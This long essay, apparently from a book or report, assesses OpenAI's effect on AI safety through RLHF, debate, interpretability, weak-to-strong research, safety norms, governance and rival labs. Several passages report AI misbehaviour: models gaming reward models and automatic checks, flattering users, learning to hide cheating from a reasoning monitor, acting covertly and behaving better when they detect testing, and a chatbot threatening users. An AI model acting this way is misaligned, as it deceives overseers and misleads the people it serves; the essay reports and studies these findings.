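The answer also depends on the model. Another reader replied that safety researchers had been doing good work on improved versions of GPT-3 before most people had heard of those models, and that ChatGPT hadn't changed their research very much. If so, GPT-3 gave researchers something new to study before the investment boom began, while ChatGPT added much less, and they probably lost more time because of it.

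## Would OpenAI's safety research have happened anyway?

If OpenAI led to powerful AI sooner, it may also have led to some of the methods for controlling it sooner. Its researchers have published influential safety work since 2017, though others might have done the same a little later. Safety research can also speed up AI development by making AI more useful, and critics say this happened with RLHF, the best-known technique from OpenAI.

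### How RLHF works

In reinforcement learning, an AI tries things and receives a numerical reward when it does well. This suits video games, which already have a score, but nobody can write a formula for a good summary or a helpful answer. RLHF uses people's judgments instead, in three steps:

1. The model writes two or more answers to the same request, and a person chooses the best one or ranks them.
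2. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict those choices by giving each answer a score.
3. Developers train the main model against the reward model. The main model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used the simplest version of the reward model's loss, the number that training tries to make small. For one comparison, it is

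loss = −log σ(*r*(better) − *r*(worse))

where *r* is the score the reward model gives an answer, "better" is the answer the person chose, and σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ) turns the difference in scores into a probability.

Suppose the reward model gives summary A a score of 2 and summary B a score of 1. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts a 73% chance that a person will choose A. If the person does choose A, the loss is 0.31. If the person chooses B, the loss is 1.31, and training raises B's score and lowers A's.

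The reward model only approximates human judgment, so the main model can learn to produce outputs that it scores too highly. Stiennon and colleagues found that people liked the summaries more after light training against the reward model, but less after much heavier training. Eventually the reward model gave higher scores to the summaries that people disliked. Developers therefore subtract a penalty from the reward when the main model's behaviour moves too far from the original.

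### How much did RLHF depend on OpenAI?

RLHF began with simulated robots and video games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of clips lasting a second or two and asked which they preferred. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 of these comparisons, made in less than an hour. Across the experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of what the systems did.

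Two of the six researchers on the 2017 project worked at OpenAI and three at DeepMind, so the labs were cooperating on safety while they competed for staff. University researchers had used human ratings and rankings to train machines for years, but for much simpler tasks. The project made the method cheap enough to use on modern AI. Training a system to play an Atari game cost about $25 in computing and $36 in labour at the minimum wage.

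DeepMind had its own plans for RLHF. Jan Leike and Shane Legg, who had worked on the 2017 project, set out a research programme with colleagues in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). DeepMind would probably have developed RLHF for games and robots without OpenAI, perhaps a year or so later.

OpenAI did more to apply RLHF to language. Geoffrey Irving, who joined in 2017, was convinced that language models were the most important place to test it, and he started a team to do so in 2018. Stiennon and colleagues then collected about 65,000 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on these comparisons to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%.

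Training a summariser with human feedback didn't require a model that only OpenAI had. The largest model that Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI trained this way had 6.7 billion parameters, and Google's T5 already had 11 billion. A university group had trained a summariser on 2,500 human ratings in 2019.

OpenAI's advantage was larger by the time of InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that followed instructions. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to write example answers to requests, most of them from OpenAI's customers, and to rank the AI's attempts. The contractors preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. On tasks where the answer should use only the information supplied, InstructGPT models made things up 21%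 of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

Google and others were already teaching models to follow instructions by training them on public collections of language tasks. Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on two of these collections, FLAN and T0, and the contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the resulting models 78% and 79% of the time. The collections consisted largely of classification and factual questions, which made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers wanted, while most wanted open-ended writing or ideas. Google could have hired contractors too, but without a similar product it had no such record of what users asked for.

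Other labs were using RLHF on chatbots by 2022, but this is weak evidence that they would have done so without OpenAI. DeepMind trained a chatbot called Sparrow this way, and Irving, who had moved there from OpenAI, was one of the researchers. Anthropic's early work also came from former OpenAI employees. A reasonable guess is that RLHF for large language models would have arrived one to three years later without OpenAI. But the models themselves would probably have arrived later too, so RLHF might have arrived at about the same stage of AI progress.

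### Debate and interpretability

RLHF depends on people being able to tell which answer is better. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a way to help them when they can't. Two AIs argue for their answers in front of a human judge, and each is rewarded for winning. The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

In one of their examples, somebody asks where to go on holiday. One AI suggests Alaska and the other Bali. Bali sounds better, until the first AI points out that the person's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge only has to follow this one line of argument, not compare every fact about the two places.

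Irving and colleagues also made a mathematical argument for debate. A judge with limited time can check solutions to problems in a class called NP, including some that would be too hard for the judge to solve. If two perfect debaters argue the case, the same judge can reach the right answer to any problem in PSPACE, a class thought to be much larger. One such problem is working out who should win from a given position in a game of Go with a limited number of turns. Real AIs and human judges are far from perfect, so the result shows only what debate could do in principle.

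The experiment was much simpler. A computer judge that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit identified it correctly 59.4% of the time. When two AIs arguing for different digits chose which pixels to reveal, its accuracy rose to 88.9%. Irving and colleagues left debates in ordinary language for future work.

All three researchers worked at OpenAI, but they didn't need its models, and debate research continued elsewhere. The original theory assumed that an honest debater could do an impossibly large amount of computation. At Google DeepMind, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras designed versions that need far less, which they described in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023). Irving also co-wrote *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which outlines how a developer might use debate in arguing that an AI is safe. By 2026 the Australian government was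 funding research on the method, including *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026). Debate research seems to have depended more on a few people, especially Irving, than on OpenAI, their employer in 2018. OpenAI may still have sped it up by bringing the three together.

OpenAI's work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI, also relied on a small group. In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues introduced the Circuits project, which studied neural networks somewhat as biologists study organisms. They claimed that networks contain understandable "features", such as a curve detector, that the connections between features form understandable "circuits", and that similar features and circuits appear in different networks.

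They tested the claim about curves in seven ways. For example, they generated images that activated a supposed curve detector as strongly as possible, and the images contained curves. They also rotated pictures and found that one detector stopped responding as the detector for the next angle became active. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) used the network's connections to work out how it detects curves, then rebuilt that method as an artificial network that people could understand.

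The main obstacle was that many neurons respond to several unrelated things. One responded to cats' faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, researchers have 25 possible relationships to untangle. Later researchers made progress with sparse autoencoders, extra networks that separate such mixtures into simpler features. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that this method found curve detectors that filled gaps in the original project's set.

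InceptionV1, the image model that Chris Olah and his colleagues studied, came from Google, as did some of the earlier research. They said all their work on the model was indebted to Alex Mordvintsev, whose explorations of image networks Google had published in 2015. Olah had worked at Google before OpenAI and could probably have done much of this research there, although OpenAI gave him a team and the freedom to spend thousands of hours on individual neurons.

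### Can a weak supervisor train a stronger AI?

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied how people could train an AI much more capable than they are, a problem that RLHF leaves open. Since no such AI existed, they used a small model in place of the human and a large one in place of the superhuman AI. The small model labelled examples, with some mistakes, and the large model learned from those labels.

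They measured how much of the gap between the two models this training closed. Suppose the small model scores 60% and the large model would score 90% after learning from correct answers. If the large model scores 75% after learning from the small model's answers, the training has closed half of the gap, because (75 − 60)/(90 − 60) = 0.5.

When Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on language tasks using answers from a model at the level of GPT-2, it typically recovered about half the performance gap between the two models. It recovered nearly 80% when they also rewarded it for confident predictions, even ones that disagreed with the weaker model. The results were much worse for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, which is what the reward model does in RLHF. The researchers concluded that plain RLHF would probably work poorly on superhuman models.

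OpenAI's researchers used models closely related to GPT-4, which outsiders couldn't train, but they published their code and pointed out that the method works with any pair of weak and strong models. OpenAI closed the team behind this work in 2024, but others have studied the method independently. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) shows mathematically that the weak teacher must still be fairly accurate and estimate its own uncertainty well, and that training for too long makes the strong model copy the teacher's mistakes. Researchers elsewhere had proposed related experiments before 2023, so OpenAI probably brought this work forward by a year or two at most.

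### Christiano's defence of RLHF

Paul Christiano, who had led much of OpenAI's RLHF research, defended it in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release. He wrote in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that he had never expected the simple version of RLHF to be enough for very powerful AI. People can't always judge the consequences of an AI's actions, and a deceptive system might behave well until it could cause harm too quickly for anyone to stop it.

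But he thought it was hard to work on these problems before somebody had built the simple version. When he started, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought training AI on expensive human judgments was impractical, so they had little interest in what would go wrong if it worked. More ambitious proposals, including debate, also need a way to learn from human judgments. Once RLHF existed, researchers could study its real failures instead of only predicting them.

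He accepted that RLHF sped up AI development somewhat by making AI more useful. His "wild" guess was that his work on RLHF and early language models put him among the 100 people who had sped up AI the most, though not the top ten, and that it brought powerful AI closer by a few days. He expected companies to adopt RLHF eventually anyway. If they had avoided it, he argued, people would have underestimated language models for longer and then caught up more abruptly.

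One reader replied that Christiano's work made no difference if other people would have developed RLHF anyway, and did harm by making AI more capable if they wouldn't have. Christiano answered that doing something sooner and differently matters even if somebody would eventually have done it, and that a harmful side effect has to be weighed against the benefits.

That seems right, but his argument then depends on whether safety researchers made good use of the extra time. He conceded that this was a weak point. Most of the follow-up research he had hoped for didn't work well on models like GPT-3, and he had underestimated the model size it would need by a factor of about 100. Safety researchers could have worked on other things and waited for companies to develop RLHF. He also thought the case against safety-minded people helping to train large language models at all was stronger than the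 case against RLHF itself.

### Did RLHF make chatbots saleable?

Christiano's critics thought he had badly underestimated RLHF's commercial value. One said RLHF was roughly the only difference between GPT-3, which had attracted fairly little public attention, and ChatGPT. Earlier chatbots had failed partly because they said offensive or embarrassing things, and RLHF gave developers a flexible way to discourage this.

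Christiano replied that ChatGPT had succeeded mainly because it was easy to use, OpenAI had trained it for conversation, and the public hadn't noticed how much language models had improved. He thought OpenAI could have achieved nearly the same result by training the model to imitate good conversations.

Comparing two OpenAI models gives a partial test of how much RLHF helped. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 on good examples and text-davinci-003, released days before ChatGPT, with RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested a real but modest improvement. The two models may also have differed in other ways, so the effect of RLHF is hard to isolate.

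InstructGPT offers a cleaner comparison, which supports the critics. Contractors preferred its answers 73% of the time to those of a GPT-3 model that had only learned to imitate the contractors' own examples. That is a substantial improvement, but it doesn't show how many people would have used a chatbot without that improvement.

The critics also pointed to the Bing chatbot that Microsoft launched in February 2023, which sometimes insulted and threatened its users. They suspected that it behaved so much worse than ChatGPT because Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Others thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly, and noted that users were provoking it by planting web pages for it to find. The critics were guessing about its training, so the episode is weak evidence.

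OpenAI's results make it difficult to separate safety research from capabilities research. Training the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop-days, less than 2% of the 3,640 that GPT-3 had needed. Ouyang and colleagues found that this training did more to make the model helpful than a hundredfold increase in size. They concluded that, for now, spending more on alignment was more cost-effective than training larger models, at least for their customers' tasks. They presented this as good news because companies are more likely to adopt a safety technique that also improves the product, but it is bad news for someone who wants AI to progress more slowly.

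RLHF did help make chatbots saleable. The strongest point in Christiano's favour is that companies would have wanted such a cheap and useful technique whether or not they cared about safety. But that also means OpenAI can claim less credit for inventing it.

### What RLHF has and hasn't achieved

Companies now routinely use RLHF and methods derived from it to train chatbots. These methods make a model much more likely to do what a user asks and to refuse some dangerous requests. In 2017 it was unclear whether anyone could train a large AI on something as vague as human approval.

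But people sometimes approve of the wrong things. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because the model had begun to flatter users and agree with almost anything. The company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training reward, and later said this had probably contributed. Stiennon and colleagues had described the same basic problem five years earlier, after training a model too hard against an imperfect measure of what people wanted.

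RLHF also works less well as AI is given harder tasks. A contractor can choose the better of two summaries but can't judge a long computer program or new research mathematics. Developers now train models on many such tasks with automatic checks, such as running a program's tests, but models sometimes learn to pass the checks without doing the task correctly.

In March 2025 OpenAI researchers reported that a second AI could catch about 95% of one kind of cheating by reading a model's written reasoning, compared with about 60% when it saw only the model's actions. When they penalised the model for reasoning about cheating, it cheated less at first, but with more of this training it learned to keep cheating without revealing it in its reasoning.

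OpenAI had an advantage in this research because it could see reasoning that it hid from its customers. But DeepSeek had released a reasoning model openly two months earlier, and Anthropic published related research on its own models within weeks. Another lab would probably have made the same discovery within a year.

That September, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests AI for deception, tried to train models not to act covertly against their instructions. They taught the models to consider a set of rules against deception before acting. In their tests, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4%. Part of that improvement may disappear in real use, because the models sometimes recognised that they were being tested and behaved better when they did. Only OpenAI could have trained o3 this way, but Anthropic or Google could have run a similar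 experiment on its own models.

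## Did OpenAI establish lasting safety norms?

OpenAI's safety techniques help only if companies use them carefully, which depends on rules and habits as well as research. OpenAI's defenders say its example made the whole industry more careful. A practice is a norm when companies follow it because others expect them to, even when doing so puts them at a disadvantage.

OpenAI gets credit for five practices. A nonprofit board controlled the company and could dismiss its chief executive. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a careful rival that got close to AGI first. From 2022 it published "system cards", reports on the risks that testers found in a model and what the company did about them. It had outsiders try to make its models misbehave before release, which security specialists call red-teaming. In December 2023 it adopted the Preparedness Framework, a policy that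 requires stronger precautions as models get better at dangerous tasks.

| Practice | Earlier example | Who did something similar later | Has OpenAI kept it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit control | Mozilla, maker of the Firefox browser | Anthropic, through a trust | Partly |
| Promise to stop and assist | None known | No other leading lab | Missing from its 2026 principles |
| System cards | Google's model cards, 2018 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI | Yes, with gaps |
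| Outside red-teaming | Computer security | Most leading labs | Yes, and expanded it in 2026 |
| Preparedness Framework | Anthropic's policy, September 2023 | Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI | Yes, but loosened it in 2025 |

OpenAI seems to have invented only one of these practices, the promise to stop competing, and nobody copied it. OpenAI has mostly kept the practices that required little sacrifice and weakened the ones that could have constrained it.

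### Reports, outside testers and danger thresholds

Google researchers proposed the model card in 2018 as a short document about what a model was for and how well it worked for different groups of people. Meta used the name "system card" in early 2022 for an explanation of how Instagram ranks posts. OpenAI extended such reports to cover dangerous abilities. More than 50 outside experts tested GPT-4, and its system card included some of the harmful answers that an early version had given. A team that later became the nonprofit METR checked whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources on its own, and found that it couldn't.

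Other labs now publish reports like OpenAI's system cards, but labs, including OpenAI, sometimes delay or skip them. In spring 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model, and Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before its model card. When xAI launched Grok 4 that July without a card, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised it publicly, and xAI published one in August. The criticism suggests that a norm exists, but a company can satisfy it by writing a report after deciding to release the model.

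Outside testing also predates GPT-4. Companies have long hired people to try to break into their computers, and DeepMind and Anthropic both published studies of red-teaming language models in 2022. In November 2026 OpenAI expanded outsiders' access by letting four organisations (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) begin evaluating its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules for settling disputes, talking to employees and publishing results. These assessments should reveal more than a few weeks of testing before a launch would, although the arrangement is voluntary.

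Under the first version of the Preparedness Framework, testers rated several kinds of risk, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, as low, medium, high or critical. OpenAI could release a model only if every rating was medium or below after safeguards, and could continue developing it only if no rating remained critical.

Anthropic had published a policy of this kind three months earlier, so OpenAI helped spread the idea but didn't originate it. Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Meta and xAI published theirs in early 2025, after 16 companies had promised at a government summit in Seoul to adopt such policies. Governments therefore deserve some of the credit.

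OpenAI's revised framework of April 2025 allowed the company to relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to do so openly and only if this didn't meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm. This is partly reasonable because a precaution achieves less when people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. But if every lab reserves this right, the least careful one can lower the standard for all of them.

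### The promise to stop competing

In its Charter, OpenAI said it feared a race in the last stages of AGI development "without time for adequate safety precautions". If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI said it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

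A believable promise like this could make a race safer. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams cut their precautions because they strongly want to keep a rival from winning. A lab willing to help the winner has less reason to cut precautions. The leader can also take more time if it doesn't expect the other lab to overtake it.

However, OpenAI left itself to judge whether the rival shared its values and how close the rival was to success. The promise also doesn't clearly apply when two labs are equally advanced, which is when a race is most dangerous.

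Events in September 2026 came close to testing the Charter's promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that neared AGI before OpenAI did. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reported that OpenAI's leaders spoke openly of AGI's arrival when they released GPT-6 Astra. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) judged that Anthropic was winning the AI race. Anthropic has a fair claim to be a safety-conscious project, yet OpenAI continued to compete with it. OpenAI could reply that its own model was just as close to AGI, so the promise didn't apply. The Charter's wording allows that reply, which is a serious weakness.

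OpenAI repeated the promise in *Planning for AGI and beyond* in February 2023, but left it out of its new principles in April 2026 (Desmarais, 2026, *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*). In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) instead expected periods when OpenAI would have to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". This could lead to a joint slowdown, but Altman didn't say what would trigger such cooperation or commit OpenAI to give way to anyone. The Charter was still on the company's website in June 2026, so OpenAI hadn't formally withdrawn the promise.

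### What Open Philanthropy got for $30 million

Some people tried to make OpenAI safer from the inside. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, the foundation whose grant Ben Hoffman had criticised, agreed to give the lab $10 million a year for three years. Holden Karnofsky, the foundation's executive director, joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other director oversaw the lab's safety and governance work.

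OpenAI had asked Open Philanthropy about money for safety research, and the foundation proposed a partnership instead. In explaining the grant, the foundation acknowledged that the case for it depended mainly on this relationship, not on what the money would pay for (Open Philanthropy, 2017). It wanted to be close to one of the few companies trying to build transformative AI and employing leading researchers, because such a company could make safety research more respectable and give researchers better careers in it. OpenAI and DeepMind fitted that description best. The foundation also rightly judged that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than groups that worked only on reducing risk.

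The board seat gave Karnofsky a vote and regular access. He planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research, analysis of future policy problems and high-quality basic research. After three years, the foundation would ask whether his involvement was making OpenAI a positive force for safety. The foundation also disclosed that Karnofsky lived with Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI and advised the foundation, and that he was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. These ties probably made him better informed, but they can't have made it easier for him to be critical of the company.

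Hoffman didn't think OpenAI needed the money from Open Philanthropy's grant. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, he reasoned that if the grant was too small to matter to OpenAI, the lab must be getting something else from it, which he thought was Open Philanthropy's endorsement of OpenAI as a safety project. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined.

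But the nonprofit raised only about $135 million in donations, so $30 million was more than a fifth of the total. The money also came in the year Sutskever was asking for eight times as many processors. OpenAI evidently needed it more than Hoffman thought, although it may have valued the endorsement as well.

A different objection is that the foundation paid for faster AI progress. The grant's defenders answer that OpenAI already existed and would have looked for investors sooner without the grant. If so, the grant may even have delayed OpenAI's turn to profit. But research is unpredictable, and a lab with less money can run fewer of the experiments that might impress an investor.

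Little is publicly known about what Karnofsky achieved on the board. People connected with the foundation have said he encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend more time on safety and governance, but that confidentiality prevents them from giving details. During his term OpenAI wrote the Charter, created the capped-profit company and made its first deal with Microsoft, but it is unclear how he affected any of these. He left in 2021, the year Daniela Amodei co-founded Anthropic. Helen Toner, who had worked for Open Philanthropy, joined the board that year and voted to dismiss Altman in 2023.

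### The attempt to remove Altman

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors (Toner, Sutskever, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo) dismissed Altman. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave no examples. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to follow him to Microsoft. Many had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and his removal put that deal at risk. When Altman returned, Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats.

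The board had all the formal power it needed, but it could not run the company without its employees, and it had done little to persuade them. Most directors had no financial stake in the company, and their main duty was to ensure safe AGI, according to Salib (2024) in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*. The board could also declare that OpenAI had achieved AGI, which would end Microsoft's right to use its technology from then on.

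It is less clear that the directors dismissed Altman because of safety concerns. Toner later said that Altman had given them inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes and that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. But a law firm that reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI concluded in March 2024 that it came from a breakdown in trust, not from concern about product safety or the pace of development. Both accounts may be right, because a board can't oversee safety if it can't trust its chief executive.

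Joshua Achiam, whom Musk had once called a jackass for worrying about safety, defended Altman on Twitter that week. In 2019 he had opposed any commercial use of AI. In 2020 he told Altman in front of colleagues that releasing something was a terrible idea, and Altman responded by asking for his advice. Achiam had since come to believe that OpenAI's releases had taught people a great deal about safety and given the public a say in how much risk to accept. He thought the board had made no case for its decision, and he signed the letter supporting Altman's return.

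Achiam acknowledged that he had a financial interest in OpenAI. His story is good evidence that Altman tolerated criticism from his staff, but Achiam hadn't heard what Altman told the directors.

The 2025 restructuring, which ended the profit cap, also weakened the board's power over AGI. An outside panel now had to confirm any declaration of AGI, and Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's technology until 2032 even if AGI arrived before then. But the attorneys general of California and Delaware got OpenAI to agree that a safety committee could halt a release and that directors would consider only the mission when deciding safety questions. These rules are clearer than the old ones, but they depend on directors willing to enforce them, and three of the four directors who voted to remove Altman in 2023 lost their seats.

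OpenAI also removed the word "safely" from its mission statement. Willison (2026) found in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* that its tax filings described AI that "safely benefits humanity" until 2023, but the 2024 version mentions only that AGI should benefit all of humanity. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, connects the removal with the restructuring. Deleting the word doesn't change any test or safeguard, so it is weak evidence about how careful OpenAI is.

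### Superalignment and the staff who left

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out within four years how to control AI much smarter than people. Sutskever and Jan Leike led the team, which produced the weak-to-strong research. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had "secured to date".

Those last words made the promise smaller than it sounded. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in 2023 and doubled its total every year. The team's 20 units would fall from 20% of the total to 10% after one year and 2.5% after three. About six people familiar with the team told Fortune that OpenAI never kept the promise, according to Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*.

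Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI closed the team. Leike wrote that his researchers had been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Daniel Kokotajlo, who had quit in April, said that only about 16 of some 30 people working on AGI safety remained by August. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) named several who had left, including co-founder John Schulman and Collin Burns, lead author of the weak-to-strong paper. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company was proud of its safety record and welcomed debate about the risks.

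Salib argues that OpenAI was the best place in the world to work on safety, so people who truly feared AI would leave only if the company had abandoned that work. This argument is too strong, because Leike and Schulman soon joined Anthropic, where they could continue working on safety. But it still reflects badly on OpenAI that the head of its main safety team thought he could do that work better at a competitor.

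OpenAI continued to do safety research. Some of the remaining staff moved to other teams where they could work on similar projects, and the company created a safety committee and appointed Zico Kolter, an expert on AI security, to its board. But it abandoned a precise public promise. It lost some talented staff and received bad publicity as a result, though its growth didn't noticeably slow.

### Brundage and the meaning of GPT-2

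Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI and left in 2024, accused the company in March 2025 of rewriting its history. In an essay, OpenAI had attributed its caution over GPT-2 to an outdated belief that AGI would arrive in one sudden leap. Brundage, who had helped plan GPT-2's staged release, said in posts quoted by Nolan that none of the caution depended on that belief and that the release was "100% consistent" with OpenAI's later policy of iterative deployment.

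He was more worried about what the essay implied for future decisions. If OpenAI treats a precaution as a mistake whenever no harm follows, people who want to delay a release will have to prove that danger is imminent. Suppose a lab delays ten models, each with a 5% chance of causing a disaster. All ten delays may be wise, even though nine or ten of them will probably look unnecessary afterwards.

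In his 2026 principles, Altman called the worry about GPT-2 "misplaced" but credited it with leading OpenAI to iterative deployment. He therefore accepted Brundage's point that the two were connected, but by calling the worry misplaced he repeated the judgment Brundage found dangerous.

### OpenAI asks for a slower race

OpenAI's leaders sounded much more cautious in 2026. In July the company disclosed that it had lost control of some of its models during a security test. That month more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition urging the US government to support an international system for slowing AI development. They wrote that competition was too intense for any lab to slow down alone. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the petition's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

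On 6 September, OpenAI's chief scientist wrote in *An Alien Mind* that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer" (Pachocki, 2026). He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common, and he wanted policies like the Preparedness Framework to become requirements that auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce.

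A week later, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must increase AI's capabilities more slowly. Altman backed the essay. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of policy, then revealed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks (Yildirim, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*, 2026).

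According to Kanchwala's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, Altman also said that OpenAI now writes a "safety case" before any large training run that should make a model much more capable. A safety case is a structured argument that the run is safe enough. He said earlier frameworks had focused on releasing finished models. OpenAI borrowed the safety case from nuclear power and other dangerous industries, where it is common. If other labs copy the practice, it could be more useful than a system card, because a model can cause harm before its developer has finished training it.

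Sceptics had reason to doubt how much would change. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra three days before Pachocki's essay. In the essay, he also explained that OpenAI was focusing on self-improving AI because he saw no other way to stay at the frontier. Altman said that pacing didn't mean stopping. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI company Cohere, called the labs' plans "a cartel by another name". Karpf agreed that the race was dangerous but objected to letting the industry police itself. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the country couldn't pause because China wouldn't, Curi and colleagues reported.

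*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how much smarter than people AI can become, with safeguards before each increase. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they presented this as a starting point for shared standards. Keeping to such a limit would be much better evidence of a norm than publishing a report, because OpenAI would have to give up far more. For now it is only a proposal, and it is meant to restrain a race that OpenAI helped to create.

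### What would other companies have done?

Google would probably have developed several of these practices without OpenAI. It had model cards by 2018, and DeepMind's founders had been asking for independent oversight since before OpenAI existed. Google also published ethical principles in June 2018, after its employees protested against a military contract. The principles included a promise not to develop AI for weapons, but Google dropped it in 2025, so OpenAI is not the only lab to have abandoned a commitment.

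Meta published model cards for its Llama models and had people red-team them. But it released the weights, so it couldn't withdraw a model if the testers had missed something. Meta published its policy on dangerous abilities only after the Seoul summit.

If OpenAI's example were very influential, it should have influenced xAI, because Musk had helped found OpenAI out of fear of AI. He set up xAI as a benefit corporation, as OpenAI's company now is, but xAI had given up that status by May 2024. It was also slow to publish a risk policy and released Grok 4 without a model card. But Musk had left OpenAI on bad terms and may not have wanted to imitate it.

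Without OpenAI, these companies would probably still have documented and tested their models, perhaps a year or two later and with less attention to catastrophic risks. It is harder to say when they would have adopted policies that tie precautions to dangerous abilities. Those policies came largely from people at Anthropic and METR, and several founders of those organisations had worked at OpenAI.

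## Did the labs founded by former OpenAI staff raise or lower risk?

Former OpenAI staff founded several of its main competitors. Others left to test AI models, forecast AI progress or advise governments. If OpenAI's founding made this work possible, it is partly responsible for the good and harm the work has done.

| Lab | Founded | Founders from OpenAI | Reason given for leaving | Position in late 2026 |
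|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2021 | Dario and Daniela Amodei, Jared Kaplan, Tom Brown, Chris Olah, Jack Clark and others | OpenAI took AI's dangers too lightly | At or near the front of the field; worth about $1.75 trillion |
| xAI | 2023 | Elon Musk | A quarrel over control, and doubt that OpenAI could catch Google | Part of SpaceX; makes the Grok models |
| Safe Superintelligence (SSI) | 2024 | Ilya Sutskever, Daniel Levy | To work only on safe superintelligence | No public product |
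| Thinking Machines Lab | 2025 | Mira Murati, John Schulman and others | Murati wanted time to explore ideas of her own | One large open-weight model, well behind the leaders |

xAI owes the least to OpenAI. Musk launched it five years after he left, and he recruited most of its first researchers from DeepMind, Google and other companies. When it released Grok 4.5 in July 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it as the best model from any company except Anthropic, according to the Washington Examiner's *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner* (2026). Musk conceded that week that Anthropic was "obviously currently the leader in AI". Ten months earlier he had thought it had no chance of winning.

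### How OpenAI trained its competitors

OpenAI brought ambitious researchers together and gave them far more hardware than a university could. In 2019, when most academics thought an experiment on a few dozen chips was large, Dario Amodei proposed training one language model, which became GPT-3, on all 10,000 chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer. Some colleagues wanted to scale up in smaller steps. Amodei argued that OpenAI should build the model as fast as possible but delay releasing it, to leave time to make it safe.

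The people who built OpenAI's models learned things that papers rarely explain, such as how to keep thousands of chips working together for weeks and how to tell a bug from a bad idea. Manheim argues that OpenAI lost its monopoly on this expertise in 2021, when about a dozen key employees left, leading to the founding of Anthropic. Four of Anthropic's founders had worked on OpenAI's scaling laws paper. Tom Brown and Benjamin Mann, who are listed first and second on the GPT-3 paper, also joined the company.

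Having worked at OpenAI also made it much easier to raise money. Anthropic raised $124 million within months of its founding, before it had anything to sell. Investors later valued SSI at $32 billion although it had no product or revenue. By September 2026, Thinking Machines was discussing a valuation of at least $40 billion, according to The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions*.

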